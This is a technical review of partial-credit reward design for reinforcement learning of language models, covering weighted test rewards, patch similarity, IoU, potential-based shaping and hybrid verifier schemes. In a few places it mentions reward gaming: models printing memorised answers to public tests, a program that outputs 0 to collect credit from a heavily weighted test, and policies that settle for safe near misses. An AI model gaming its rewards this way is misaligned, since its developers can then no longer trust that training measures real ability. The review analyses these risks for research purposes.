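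The evidence on the physics factor is mixed. The 7-billion-parameter model trained with the full reward passed 68% of the time on the equations it was trained on, slightly below the 71% without that factor. On new equations, it passed at least once in eight attempts 57% of the time, compared with 33% without the factor. Checking the residual might teach habits that carry over to unfamiliar equations, but with so few programs, variation between training runs could also explain much of the gap.

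### Near misses in school mathematics

A delay or a solver's error is a continuous quantity, whereas the answer to a school mathematics problem is a number that is either right or wrong, so 41 is wrong when the answer is 42. Jha and Kumar tested numerical credit on the GSM8K word problems. Their student model, Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, learned from a mathematics model three times its size.

A correct answer earned 0.30, plus up to 0.15 depending on how many of the four answers to the problem agreed with the most common one. A wrong answer earned $0.1/(1+e)$, where $e$ is the absolute error divided by the size of the true value or by 1, whichever is larger. Because this part of the training doesn't subtract a group mean, it raises the probability of every rewarded answer, including wrong ones, in proportion to its reward.

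In the first 100 steps, about 49% of answers were correct, and the researchers count only another 6% as earning partial credit. (Their abstract gives the starting share as 38%, but the text reports 49%.) They count an answer only if $1/(1+e)$ exceeds 0.1, which means a relative error below 900%. Any guess from 0 to just under ten times the true value meets this threshold, but only 12% of the wrong answers did. Perhaps most of the others contained no readable number. If so, the credit mainly separated answers with a number from answers without one.

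The reported effect is nevertheless large. Over five seeds, the full method solved 69.8% of the test problems, with a standard deviation of 0.5 points. Removing only the numerical credit lowered this to 66.3%, the largest drop from removing any single component. That drop accounts for most of the method's 4.4-point lead over the strongest baseline, which combined distillation with a binary reward.

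The study isolates the effect of numerical credit only when the other eight components are present. Removing the nine components one at a time produced losses that add up to 18.5 points, while removing them all together produced a loss of 6.7. Jha and Kumar infer that the components strengthen one another. If so, the 3.5 points are what the credit adds alongside the other eight, and its effect alone could be much smaller. The study lacks the run that would measure this, with only numerical credit added to the binary baseline.

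The size of the effect is also hard to explain. Training used 400 steps, with four problems per step and four answers per problem, for a total of 6,400 answers. If the early rate held throughout, about 390 wrong answers received credit above the researchers' threshold, each with at most a third of the weight of a correct answer. It is unclear how so few answers, with so little weight, could make this the most valuable component in the system. Repeating the experiment independently would be more useful here than testing another variant of the formula.

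### Early signal and late refinement

The shape of the reward curve determines when in training the reward can help. A reward that reaches zero at the verifier's tolerance has little effect until several answers in a group pass, so its benefit should grow as the policy improves. Consistent with this, Fang and colleagues found that five-minute accuracy fell near the end of training in several of the binary transit runs, while the graded reward kept its advantage. They caution that 100 steps may be too few to show how the methods behave over longer training.

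A reward that shrinks as error grows, without ever reaching zero, can guide training before any answer passes, but only if its scale suits the size of the model's errors. The physics study used an exponential score of this kind, yet its 3-billion- and 7-billion-parameter models never passed on the equations of incompressible flow, while the 14-billion-parameter model passed 62% of the time. The 3-billion-parameter model's best programs had a median error of 100%, which gives a score close to zero.

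Few experiments have tested numerical partial credit on models that almost never succeed, the hardest case for a binary reward. In three studies, the models' first correct answers came from something other than partial credit. Cai and colleagues began with coding models that almost never wrote an accurate solver, but trained them to imitate 2,048 example programs before reinforcement learning. Zhang and colleagues chose questions that their model could sometimes answer. Jha and Kumar started with a student model that already solved nearly half its problems, a rate at which a binary reward usually provides plenty of signal.

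## Partial credit for answers made of several parts

A computer program has no relative error. If a coding problem comes with ten tests and a program passes seven, the obvious partial-credit score is 0.7, the share of tests passed. This is the pass-rate reward. For a suite of $K$ tests, let $p_j$ be 1 if the program passes test $j$ and 0 if it fails. The pass rate and its more general, weighted form are

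$$R_{\text{pass}} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{j=1}^{K} p_j, \qquad R_{\text{weighted}} = \sum_{j=1}^{K} w_j\, p_j,$$

where $w_j$ is the credit for test $j$. Setting every weight to $1/K$ gives the pass rate. The binary reward is 1 only if every $p_j$ is 1. The same formulas cover any answer whose parts a verifier can check separately, such as the database fields in Zhou and colleagues' experiment or an instruction that sets two constraints.

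Some programming contests for people give partial credit and others score each problem all-or-nothing, as *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions* (2026) describes. The International Olympiad in Informatics divides each problem into subtasks with different limits on the input, and contestants earn points for each subtask whose tests they pass, so a correct but slow algorithm earns some points. At the world finals of the International Collegiate Programming Contest, a team gets credit for a problem only when a submission passes all the hidden tests.

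### How easy tests outweigh hard ones

The pass rate gives every test equal weight, but most tests in a typical suite are easy. In *Beyond Binary*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) measured this with the language model Qwen3-8B before any reinforcement learning. They counted a test as easy if more than 80% of the model's programs passed it. In TACO, a large collection of programming problems, 53% of the problems had suites in which over 90% of the tests were easy. The figures for two other collections were 58% and 57%. The imbalance grew during training, because tests of medium difficulty became easy too.

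To see the effect on an update, let $\rho_j$ be the share of programs in the group that pass test $j$. The group's mean reward is then $\sum_j w_j \rho_j$, and a program's reward minus that mean is

$$\sum_{j} w_j\,(p_j - \rho_j).$$

In a hypothetical example, a group of eight programs is run on a suite of nine easy tests and one hard one. Program A passes all the easy tests and fails the hard one. Program B passes the hard test but only six of the easy ones. Each of the other six programs fails the hard test and one easy test, and no two programs fail the same easy test. Every easy test therefore has a pass rate of 7/8, or 0.875, and the hard test has a pass rate of 1/8, or 0.125.

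| Program | Easy tests passed | Hard test | Pass rate | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | fails | 0.9 | +2 |
| Each of six others | 8 | fails | 0.8 | 0 |
| B | 6 | passes | 0.7 | −2 |

The easy tests supply 0.7875 of the mean reward of 0.8, so a program beats the mean mainly by passing more easy tests than the other programs. B gains 0.0875 relative to the mean by passing the hard test, but loses the same amount for each of the three easy tests it fails. So the update makes B less likely, even though it is the only program that passed the hard test.

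Wang and colleagues call this effect cardinality bias, because it comes from the number of easy tests. They attribute it to the easy tests' share of the group mean and prove a bound on that share. But an easy test that all eight programs pass adds the same amount to every reward, and subtracting the mean removes it, so easy tests do harm only when programs differ on them. Such differences are more likely in a large suite, especially if one mistake, such as mishandling an empty input, causes a dozen easy tests to fail together.

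### Weighting the tests

One remedy is to sort the tests into levels and assign each level a fixed amount of credit. *MiMo* (2025), a report on a reasoning model from the Chinese company Xiaomi, describes a method based on the Olympiad's subtasks. Xiaomi's developers ran several models on each problem, grouped the tests by how often the models' programs passed them, and then tried two schemes. The soft scheme divides a level's credit equally among its tests, while the strict scheme gives a level's credit only if the program passes every test in that level and in all easier ones.

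If the nine easy tests form one level and the hard test forms another, each worth half a point, the soft scheme gives B 0.83, A 0.5 and the other programs 0.44. The strict scheme gives A 0.5 and every other program, including B, 0. The strict scheme suits problems where passing a hard test means little unless the basics work, but it brings back much of the binary reward's sparsity.

Wang and colleagues' method, VeRPO (Verifiable Dense Reward Policy Optimization), resembles the soft scheme without fixed levels. It recalculates each test's weight from the pass rates in the current group:

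$$w_j = \frac{e^{-\alpha \rho_j}}{\hat N(\rho_j) + \delta}, \qquad \hat N(\rho_j) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \exp\!\left(-\frac{(\rho_j-\rho_k)^2}{2\sigma^2}\right).$$

The numerator gives harder tests more weight. With $\alpha = 2$, the value used in the experiments, it is close to 1 for a test that almost no program passes and 0.14 for one that every program passes. The denominator estimates how many tests have a similar pass rate. A test with the same pass rate adds 1 to this count, and a test with a very different one adds almost nothing. (The width $\sigma$ controls what counts as similar, and $\delta$ is a small constant that keeps the division stable.)

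The paper's examples set $\sigma$ to half the standard deviation of the pass rates. With that setting, the count in the ten-test suite is 9 for each easy test and 1 for the hard one, and the weights are about 0.019 and 0.78. The next table gives the advantages under three sets of weights. VeRPO only subtracts the mean, but the advantages in the table are also divided by the standard deviation so that the columns are comparable.

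| Program | Equal weights | Difficulty only | Difficulty and density |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | +2.00 | +0.67 | −0.31 |
| Each of six others | 0 | −0.52 | −0.39 |
| B | −2.00 | +2.44 | +2.64 |

Difficulty weights alone put B on top here because the hard test is worth about 4.5 easy ones and B failed only three easy tests. In larger suites, these weights can fail because many easy tests can outweigh a few hard ones. Wang and colleagues give an example with 100 easy tests, each passed 95% of the time, and 10 hard tests, each passed 20% of the time. One program passes 90 easy tests and no hard ones, and another passes 50 easy tests and 5 hard ones. With difficulty weights, the first program scores about 13.5 and the second about 10.9. Dividing the weights by density reverses the order, giving the first program 0.13 and the second 0.41.

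In another of the paper's examples, two programs each pass 90 of 100 easy tests, and one also passes the only hard test. With difficulty weights, even the program that passes the hard test gets a negative advantage, −0.21, because the average program passes 95 easy tests. Dividing by density raises its advantage to +0.53.

The correction can give a program too much credit for passing one hard test. In the ten-test suite, the hard test is worth more than four times as much as the nine easy tests combined, so a program that passed only the hard test would far outscore A. That is reasonable if passing the hard test takes a better algorithm, but not if the test's expected output happens to be 0 and the program prints 0 for every input.

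VeRPO therefore adds a separate binary reward for passing the whole test suite. The policy can make up to four attempts at a problem and gets the test results after each one. The full-pass reward shrinks by 5% per attempt. VeRPO calculates one advantage from the weighted tests and another from the full-pass reward, then adds them with equal weight. If no program in the group passes every test, as in the ten-test example, only the weighted tests contribute to the update.

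### VeRPO's results

Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on about 7,400 TACO problems, sampling ten answers per problem. Under the binary reward, 60% to 70% of groups typically had zero advantage. Under VeRPO, that share was below 25% for most of training and kept falling.

They also compared several versions of the reward. The scores below are the percentages of problems solved on Codeforces, a set of competition problems, and LiveCodeBench, a benchmark of more recent ones.

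| Reward | Codeforces | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|
| Binary | 31.61 | 30.50 |
| Pass rate | 29.41 | 29.64 |
| Difficulty weights | 35.23 | 30.28 |
| Difficulty and density weights | 37.62 | 31.14 |
| VeRPO's full-pass reward alone | 34.68 | 30.64 |
| Pass rate plus full-pass reward | 35.75 | 32.00 |
| Difficulty weights plus full-pass reward | 35.11 | 30.57 |
| Full VeRPO | 40.44 | 33.07 |

On both benchmarks, the raw pass rate did worse than the binary reward, even though it left far fewer groups without a signal. Adding the full-pass reward made it do better than the binary reward, and using VeRPO's weights as well gave the best result.

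The paper's text doesn't match its table on difficulty weighting. Wang and colleagues write that difficulty weights alone score below the binary baseline, especially on harder benchmarks such as Codeforces. In the table, difficulty weights score 35.23 on Codeforces, 3.6 points above the binary reward. They do score below it on LiveCodeBench and on both versions of BigCodeBench, a benchmark of practical programming tasks. This discrepancy doesn't affect the case for dividing by density, because the density-corrected weights beat the difficulty weights on all five benchmarks in the comparison.

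Partial credit accounts for only part of VeRPO's 8.83-point gain over the binary baseline on Codeforces. VeRPO's full-pass reward is nearly binary, and training with it without any partial credit scored 34.68, about three points above the baseline. The discount for extra attempts may account for some of that difference. Adding the weighted tests to the full-pass reward raised the score by 5.8 points, while adding the raw pass rate raised it by only 1.1.

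The gain was also largest on Codeforces. Averaged over six benchmarks, VeRPO beat the binary reward by 3.12 points when the model could make four attempts, and by 1.26 points when it trained and answered with a single attempt. A smaller model, Qwen3-4B, gained 3.53 points on average. The method adds only about a tenth of a second to each training iteration. The paper doesn't report how much results vary across training runs, so differences of a point or so may be noise.

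### When the pass rate ranks the wrong program first

A more extensive test of the raw pass rate also found no lasting benefit. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Pass-Rate Reward in Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation*, trained three models on competitive programming problems for 768 steps, with 16 programs per problem and identical settings for both rewards. They trained all three models with GRPO and one also with RLOO, which compares each answer with the average of the others but doesn't divide by the standard deviation. The table gives the percentage of test problems solved with one program and with the best of 16.

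| Model and algorithm | One program: binary | One program: pass rate | Best of 16: binary | Best of 16: pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, GRPO | 40.6 | 40.9 | 57.6 | 55.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, RLOO | 41.0 | 40.8 | 58.8 | 57.1 |
| Qwen3-4B, GRPO | 46.4 | 44.2 | 59.1 | 56.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, GRPO | 22.9 | 22.8 | 30.5 | 28.8 |

The pass-rate reward trailed in all four comparisons at 16 programs. It sped up early training in the first of these runs, but the binary reward caught up. The first model solved almost the same training problems with either reward. Out of 3,521 problems, it solved 52 only with the binary reward and 45 only with the pass-rate reward, even though partial credit is supposed to help most with problems that the binary reward can't teach.

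Lack of variety in the rewards can't explain this, because 77.5% of the groups whose rewards differed at all contained at least three different pass rates. Li and colleagues therefore tested whether the updates made correct programs more likely. They took an early checkpoint and 392 problems on which no program in the group passed every test, and used a stronger model to find a correct reference solution to each problem. Then they applied one small update based on the pass rates and measured how much more likely the reference solution became. On most problems its probability barely changed. When they added a rewritten correct solution to the group, the same kind of update clearly made the reference solution more likely.

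The programs in a group often pushed the model toward conflicting approaches. In one problem, the task is to compute, for each position in a grid, the product of all the other numbers modulo 12,345. A brute-force program that computed the huge product of the whole grid and divided it by each number passed 84% of the tests but was too slow on large inputs. Another program was closer to the correct method but passed fewer tests because of a logical error. The update made the model more likely to use the brute-force approach and less likely to use the one that needed only a small fix.

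To measure how common such cases were, Li and colleagues had the language model DeepSeek-R1 compare each failed program with the correct solution. It classed some failures as close to correct and others as using a different or far too slow approach. Both types appeared in the groups for 318 of the 392 problems. On 36.5% of those 318, the best-scoring wrong approach had a higher pass rate than the best-scoring near-correct program. On 57.4% of all 392, at least one wrong approach got a positive advantage while a near-correct program got a negative one.

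The second figure depends heavily on the judge. With other prompts and with GPT-5.4 as the judge, it ranged from about 22% to 42%, while the first figure stayed between 29% and 37%. Either way, pass rates often violate the condition that sound methods earn more partial credit than unsound ones.

VeRPO's weights could fix some of these cases. Few programs pass the tests with large inputs, so those tests would get high weights, and the brute-force program would lose much of its credit. But a nearly correct program that fails every test would still get zero reward under any weighting.

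Li and colleagues also tried a reward that gave harder tests more weight, modelled on *MiMo*. The model trained with it solved 40.4% of problems with one program per problem, no better than with the binary reward. This isn't a test of VeRPO, because they labelled each test's difficulty only once, before training, and added no full-pass reward. They caution that their version may differ from Xiaomi's, whose full details aren't public. An independent comparison with VeRPO's recalculated weights would show whether recalculating the weights helps.

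Some developers avoid the problem by keeping the binary reward. According to VentureBeat's *DeepCoder delivers top coding performance in efficient 14B open model*, the team behind the coding model DeepCoder chose an outcome-only reward, which stops the model from learning to print memorised answers to public tests or to solve only the simple cases.

### Similarity to a reference patch

Running tests is difficult for many real software projects because each project needs a working environment. In *SWE-RL*, Wei, Duchenne and colleagues (2025) ran no code during training. They gave Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct a bug report and the relevant files from a public project and had it propose a patch, a set of changes to the code. A patch in the wrong format scored −1. Any other patch scored from 0 to 1 based on its textual similarity to the patch the project's developers had accepted, measured with a standard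 Python text-comparison tool.

The researchers compared this graded score with a reward of 1 for an exact match and 0 otherwise. The exact-match reward still averaged close to zero at the end of training, because the same fix can be written in many ways. The graded reward produced better repairs, although both rewards taught the format about equally well. This is good evidence that partial credit works better than requiring an exact textual match, but it doesn't show that a similarity score works better than a binary reward based on tests, which would accept any patch that works.

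After training, the model's first-choice patches fixed 34.8% of the issues in SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems, when the researchers told it which files to edit. A version trained to imitate worked examples fixed 29.6%. Both formatted about 96% of their patches correctly, so the difference between them came from how well they repaired the code. The untrained model fixed only 5.4%, but it formatted only 12.2% of its patches correctly, so much of the improvement over it may have come from learning the format.

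A patch can score high on similarity and still not work. Suppose a function leaves out the last item of a list, and the developers' fix is `return items[start:end+1]`. A patch that reads `return items[start:end-1]` differs by one character and scores 0.96, although it makes the bug worse. A patch that reads `return items[start:1+end]` does the same thing as the developers' fix but scores only 0.92. In a real patch, the unchanged lines around the fix would push both scores closer to 1. Wei and colleagues acknowledge that scoring text instead of behaviour may discourage the model from exploring other solutions that work equally well.

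*Satori-SWE* (2025) reports that a string-matching reward reduced syntax errors but did not improve the model's reasoning. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) found that a language model's judgment of whether two patches mean the same thing worked better as a reward than text similarity. Text similarity was unreliable below a score of 0.5, while the language model's judgment remained useful even when the patches had little in common. A designer without runnable tests could therefore give no credit below some minimum similarity, but this would remove the training signal from groups in which every patch falls below that minimum.

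### Overlap with an image region

When a model has to locate an object in a picture, its answer is usually a rectangle, and the standard graded score is intersection over union (IoU). If $P$ is the predicted region and $T$ the true one, then

$$\text{IoU} = \frac{\text{area}(P \cap T)}{\text{area}(P \cup T)}.$$

IoU is 1 for a perfect match and 0 for regions that don't overlap. The same error in pixels lowers the score more for a small object. Shifting a square box sideways by 10 pixels gives an IoU of 0.82 if the box is 100 pixels wide, but 0.33 if it is 20 pixels wide. A box that misses the target scores 0 whether it is next to the target or at the far edge of the picture, so IoU can't guide a policy whose boxes never overlap it.

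In *VLM-R1*, Shen, Liu and colleagues (2025) used IoU as the main reward for finding the object that a sentence describes, plus a reward for the right format. They trained the 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-VL on sentences about an object's appearance or position, then tested it on sentences that require outside knowledge, such as which player in a football photograph is the goalkeeper. The model scored 63.16, compared with 54.82 for one trained by imitation. The two models differ in their whole training method, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of grading the overlap.

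A model can score a high IoU even when it chooses the wrong object. If the sentence asks for a cup and the model draws its box around the cup and saucer, the true box may fill 80% of the predicted one, giving an IoU of 0.8. IoU also leaves the model's written reasoning unsupervised, as *Aligning Thoughts with Answers* (2026) points out, so the reasoning may identify one object while the box surrounds another.

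Pictures with several objects need an extra rule, because a model can list more boxes than there are objects. Shen and colleagues multiplied a standard detection score by the ratio of true objects to predicted ones, capped at 1. If a picture has three objects and the model draws 12 boxes, it keeps a quarter of its score. They found that this penalty improved performance.

Whether overlap deserves credit depends on what the box is for. An agent that operates a computer only needs to click somewhere inside the right button, so a click near the edge works as well as one in the centre. For this task, *MAI-UI Technical Report* (2025) found that dense rewards performed about the same as a simple reward for landing inside the button, and MAI-UI's developers kept the simple one. *GUI-C²* (2026) rewards the click itself and adds an IoU reward for a separate box that helps the system decide whether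 to refine its answer.

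## Combining partial credit with the correctness reward

Most designers who use partial credit also keep the correctness reward, so they have to decide how much a near miss should count relative to a right answer. Reinforcement-learning theory has one general guarantee about when adding a second reward leaves the optimal policy unchanged, but it doesn't cover partial credit on a final answer. Understanding why helps designers choose the weight, cap and schedule for partial credit.

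### Potential-based shaping

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, identified a kind of extra reward that never changes which policies are best. The designer gives each state $s$ a number $\Phi(s)$, its potential, which might estimate how promising the state is. A learner that moves from $s$ to $s'$ then receives, on top of the task's own reward,

$$F(s, s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s).$$

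Here $\gamma$ is the discount factor, a number no greater than 1 that multiplies a reward once for each step of delay.

The proof adds up these terms along a trajectory $s_0, s_1, \dots, s_T$:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \gamma^t \big[\gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)\big] = \gamma^T\,\Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0).$$

Every potential between the first and the last appears twice, with a plus sign when the learner arrives and a minus sign when it leaves, so the two cancel. If the task never ends, $\gamma$ is below 1, and the potentials are bounded, then the term $\gamma^T\Phi(s_T)$ shrinks to zero, leaving only $-\Phi(s_0)$. The policy doesn't choose its starting state, so every policy's total reward changes by the same amount and their ranking doesn't change. The learner also can't gain extra reward by going in circles, which a simulated bicycle once did under a poorly designed reward for progress.

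Ng and colleagues also proved a converse, that any other form of added reward can make a worse policy look best in some environment unless the designer knows more about the task. *Calculus on MDPs* (Jenner, van Hoof and Gleave, 2022) showed that knowing which moves are impossible isn't enough to prevent this, as long as the learner can still control which of the possible next states it reaches.

The guarantee covers the ranking of policies but not the speed of learning. In *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, Müller and Kudenko (2025) gave a learner in a 25-by-25 grid the best potential available, the true value of each square. The learner soon found the route when its initial value estimates were 0, but it still hadn't converged after 100,000 steps when they were 1 or −1.

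### Why the guarantee doesn't cover a final answer

A language model's answer is a finite sequence of states that starts with the prompt $s_0$, adds a new state with each token, and ends with the finished answer $s_T$. With no discounting ($\gamma = 1$), the shaping rewards add up to $\Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0)$, and the first term no longer vanishes.

Müller and Kudenko explain why the final potential must be zero. At each step, shaping subtracts the potential it added at the step before, so any potential added at the last step would never be subtracted. Bahrpeyma (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, states the condition slightly more generally, allowing any final potential that doesn't depend on the learner's actions.

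Suppose the potential of a physics prompt is 0.2. The potential rises to 0.6 if the model writes the right formula and falls to 0.1 if it writes a wrong one.

| Step | Right formula | Wrong formula |
|---|---|---|
| Choose a formula | 0.6 − 0.2 = +0.4 | 0.1 − 0.2 = −0.1 |
| Do the arithmetic | 0.7 − 0.6 = +0.1 | 0.1 − 0.1 = 0 |
| Finish | 0 − 0.7 = −0.7 | 0 − 0.1 = −0.1 |
| Total | −0.2 | −0.2 |

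Both answers end up with −0.2, as would any other answer to this prompt. GRPO scores the whole answer and subtracts the group's mean, which removes the constant. If every answer is wrong, each still has zero advantage.

The designer could instead make the final potential measure closeness to the true value, such as $1/(1+e)$, where $e$ is the relative error. The shaping total is then $1/(1+e)$ minus a constant, so the leftover term is the partial credit and the objective has changed. Adding 1 for a correct answer doesn't always restore the ranking of policies that the correctness reward alone would give. In the earlier example with a true value of 100, the policy that always answers 102 averages 0.98, while one that answers 100 in 40% of attempts and 5,000 in the rest averages 0.81.

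With partial credit added, a policy that always gives the true value still earns the most reward. Unlike potential-based shaping, though, partial credit doesn't preserve the ranking of imperfect policies, and a model in training is always one of these.

Potential-based shaping was useful in its original setting because many learners there update their value estimates after every step. Wiewiora proved in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that such a learner makes the same updates as one that receives no shaping but starts with the potentials added to its value estimates. GRPO has no value estimates for the potentials to improve.

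### What the extensions guarantee

Later researchers relaxed the theorem in several ways. Bahrpeyma describes a 2012 result by Devlin and Kudenko that lets the potential change during training. The ranking of policies stays the same if the learner adds the new state's potential on arrival and subtracts the old state's potential on departure, and if its actions can't affect the final potential. For a single score at the end of an answer, these terms cancel just as they do with a fixed potential.

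Another extension gives potentials to actions as well as states. Behboudian, Satsangi and colleagues (2020), in *Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice*, explain that the learner must then add the potential back whenever it picks an action, or its choices will be biased. They also proved that a published method for learning such potentials from arbitrary advice needs this correction even when the potentials start at zero, contrary to its inventors' claim. When they added the correction, good advice no longer sped up learning.

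*Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (Forbes, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that multiplies the shaping reward by a coefficient, which starts at 1 and falls by a fixed amount each episode until it reaches 0. After that, the learner optimises only the original reward. The guarantee that shaping won't change the optimal policy therefore applies only to the end of training, and it helps only if the learner has enough time left to correct any mistakes the shaping taught it.

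Forbes and colleagues also analyse methods that add a shaping reward during an episode and subtract it later. If the delay between adding and subtracting the reward is zero, the method is the same as no shaping. Partial credit on a finished answer arrives at the last step, so the delay is always zero.

Their new method drops the subtraction. It changes the shaping reward only when that reward would make a worse action look at least as good as the best one, or make the best one look worse. This worked in Montezuma's Revenge, a video game with very rare rewards, where the fading and subtracting methods did no better than an uncorrected exploration bonus. But it relies on networks that estimate each action's value, and Bahrpeyma notes that its guarantee also assumes training settles on a stable policy. Of these extensions, only fading is easy to use in GRPO with one score per answer.

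### How much weight a near miss should get

Suppose a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong answer earns $w g$, where $g$ is its partial credit between 0 and 1 and $w$ is the weight. A cautious policy that is never right but always gets $g = 0.9$ has an average reward of $0.9w$. A bold policy that is right with probability $p$ and otherwise earns nothing has an average reward of $p$. The cautious policy therefore has the higher average whenever $0.9w > p$. At $w = 0.5$, the bold policy must be right more than 45% of the time to have the higher average.

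The threshold depends on whether a correct answer earns the partial credit on top of its 1. If it does, for a total of $1 + w$, the bold policy averages $p(1+w)$ and needs only $p > 0.9w/(1+w)$.

| Weight $w$ | Success rate needed if a correct answer earns 1 | If it earns $1 + w$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 9% | 8% |
| 0.25 | 22.5% | 18% |
| 0.5 | 45% | 30% |
| 1 | 90% | 45% |

The bold policy's failures may earn something too. If they average partial credit $h$, its threshold in the first scheme falls to

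$$p > \frac{w\,(g - h)}{1 - w h}.$$

With $w = 0.5$, $g = 0.9$ and $h = 0.5$, this is 27% rather than 45%. A designer can estimate $g$ and $h$ by scoring samples of low-effort guesses and of honest failed attempts.

Jha and Kumar's reward for school mathematics, for example, corresponds to a weight of at most one third (0.1 against 0.30). A policy that always earned 0.9 of the partial credit would earn more reward than a bold policy that was right less than 30% of the time. Their student model was already right about half the time, so the partial credit did little to favor caution.

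The weight also determines what happens to near misses within a group. Suppose four answers include one correct answer, two near misses with $g = 0.9$ and one that earns nothing. Their advantages are:

| Weight $w$ | Correct | Each near miss | Worthless answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | +1.72 | −0.50 | −0.72 |
| 0.5 | +1.48 | −0.07 | −1.34 |
| 1 | +0.74 | +0.49 | −1.72 |

When the partial-credit weight $w$ is low, the update moves probability from the near misses to the correct answer. Once $w$ passes about 0.56, the update raises the probability of the near misses as well.

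These calculations favour a small weight, most strongly when success is rare. If the bold policy is right 1% of the time, $w$ must be below about 0.011 for that policy to earn the higher expected reward. A weight this small can still teach the model when every answer in a group is wrong, because GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation, which makes the advantages practically the same at $w = 0.01$ as at $w = 1$. Once a right answer appears in the group, the correctness reward dominates.

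### Keeping wrong answers below right ones

A weight below 1 in the first scheme also caps partial credit, so no wrong answer can earn as much as a correct one. Designers can accidentally lose this property by adding several terms together.

Sahoo (2025), in *The Good, The Bad, and The Hybrid*, trained a model on school mathematics with an uncapped continuous reward. Its correctness term combined three measures of closeness: $\exp(-e)$, where $e$ is the relative error; a score that falls as the log ratio grows; and a bonus for being within a factor of ten. If the true value is 42, an answer of 41 earns between 97.6% and 100% of the correctness reward for 42, whatever the weights of the three measures. Other terms rewarded fluent text, longer reasoning and the presence of mathematical symbols. A solution ending in 41 could therefore outscore one ending in 42 if it were slightly more fluent.

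The remedy is to compute the whole sum for a wrong answer and then cap it below the lowest reward for a correct one. Every correct answer then earns more than every wrong one, but a policy that is correct more often can still earn a lower average reward. The cautious policy above earns a higher average reward than a bold policy with a 40% success rate, even though $w = 0.5$ keeps the reward for each of its answers below that of any correct answer.

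A cap also relies on an accurate verifier. Tao, Kulikov and colleagues (2026), in *Hybrid Reinforcement*, tested three rule-based checkers on 750 answers to mathematics problems that are hard to check, often because the answer is a list or a formula that can take many forms. The checkers almost never accepted a wrong answer, but they recognised only 10%, 39% and 68% of the correct ones. Under a tight cap, the correct answers they missed would earn hardly more than nonsense. A learned reward model, at its most lenient threshold, recognised 92% of the correct answers but also accepted 46% of the wrong ones.

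### Scaling a dense score within each class

Tao and colleagues combined the two sources. The verifier sorts the answers in a group into right and wrong, and the reward model's score ranks the answers within each class. For an answer with score $r$, let

$$u = \frac{r - r_{\min}}{r_{\max} - r_{\min} + \epsilon},$$

where $r_{\min}$ and $r_{\max}$ are the lowest and highest scores in the answer's own class and $\epsilon$ is a small constant. The reward is then

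$$R = \begin{cases} -\alpha + 2\alpha u & \text{if the verifier rejects the answer,} \\ (1-\beta) + 2\beta u & \text{if it accepts the answer.} \end{cases}$$

With $\alpha = \beta = 0.05$, wrong answers earn between −0.05 and 0.05, and right answers earn between 0.95 and 1.05. The ranges can't overlap as long as $\alpha + \beta$ is below 1. Rewards still differ within a group whose answers are all wrong or all right.

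The researchers first trained Qwen3-4B-Base to imitate its own correct solutions. They then ran GRPO once for each combination of three rewards and three kinds of training problem. Each run used 2,000 problems and eight answers per problem. Each cell below shows average accuracy on four benchmarks that a program can check, followed by average accuracy on two harder-to-check benchmarks that GPT-4o graded.

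| Training problems | Reward model only | Verifier only | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy to verify | 56.4 / 54.6 | 58.3 / 57.1 | 62.0 / 66.3 |
| Hard to verify | 55.1 / 53.7 | 47.4 / 54.2 | 56.8 / 56.5 |
| Mixed | 55.1 / 54.0 | 56.1 / 58.9 | 58.8 / 64.1 |

The hybrid reward did best in every comparison. With a second model, OctoThinker-8B, its lead over the verifier on easy-to-verify training problems was smaller, at 2.5 and 2.3 points.

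A simple weighted average of the two signals didn't work. With weights of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9 on the verifier's verdict, accuracy on the checkable benchmarks was 57.6, 58.7 and 55.9, against 58.3 for the verifier alone. This may be partly because the reward model's raw scores can differ by ten points or more. If the blend used them without rescaling, a ten-point lead would outweigh correctness even when the verdict had 90% of the weight. The comparison shows that some structure is necessary, but a weighted sum with a well-chosen scale might have done better than these three.

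Most of the benefit came from grading the wrong answers. Grading only the right answers raised accuracy on the checkable benchmarks from 59.4 to 60.3, grading only the wrong ones raised it to 61.4, and grading both raised it to 62.0. This fits the idea that partial credit matters most in groups where no answer is correct.

The width of the ranges also mattered. On easy-to-verify training problems, widening $\alpha$ from 0.05 to 0.1 and 0.2 lowered accuracy from 62.0 to 60.3 and 59.4, which removed most of the lead over the verifier. On mixed problems, 0.1 was best. Tao and colleagues used the best width for each kind of problem in their main results, but they compared the widths on the same benchmarks, so the main gains are probably somewhat overstated.

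Another of their components is harder to explain. They multiply all the rewards in a group by a factor that is larger when the reward model's scores vary more, and they report that this added 1.2 points on the checkable benchmarks. But such a factor cancels out of the advantages under GRPO's usual formula. Their list of settings doesn't mention a different one. If they used the usual formula, the 1.2 points are noise, and gains of similar size elsewhere in the paper deserve the same suspicion. (The benchmark scores average eight sampling seeds, which doesn't measure how much separate training runs differ.)

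It is also uncertain how well the reward model judges wrong answers. In a check on one training step, it usually scored right answers above wrong ones, with a median of 0.92 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. But the verifier already separates right answers from wrong ones, so the hybrid reward instead uses the score to rank wrong answers against each other, which the check didn't measure.

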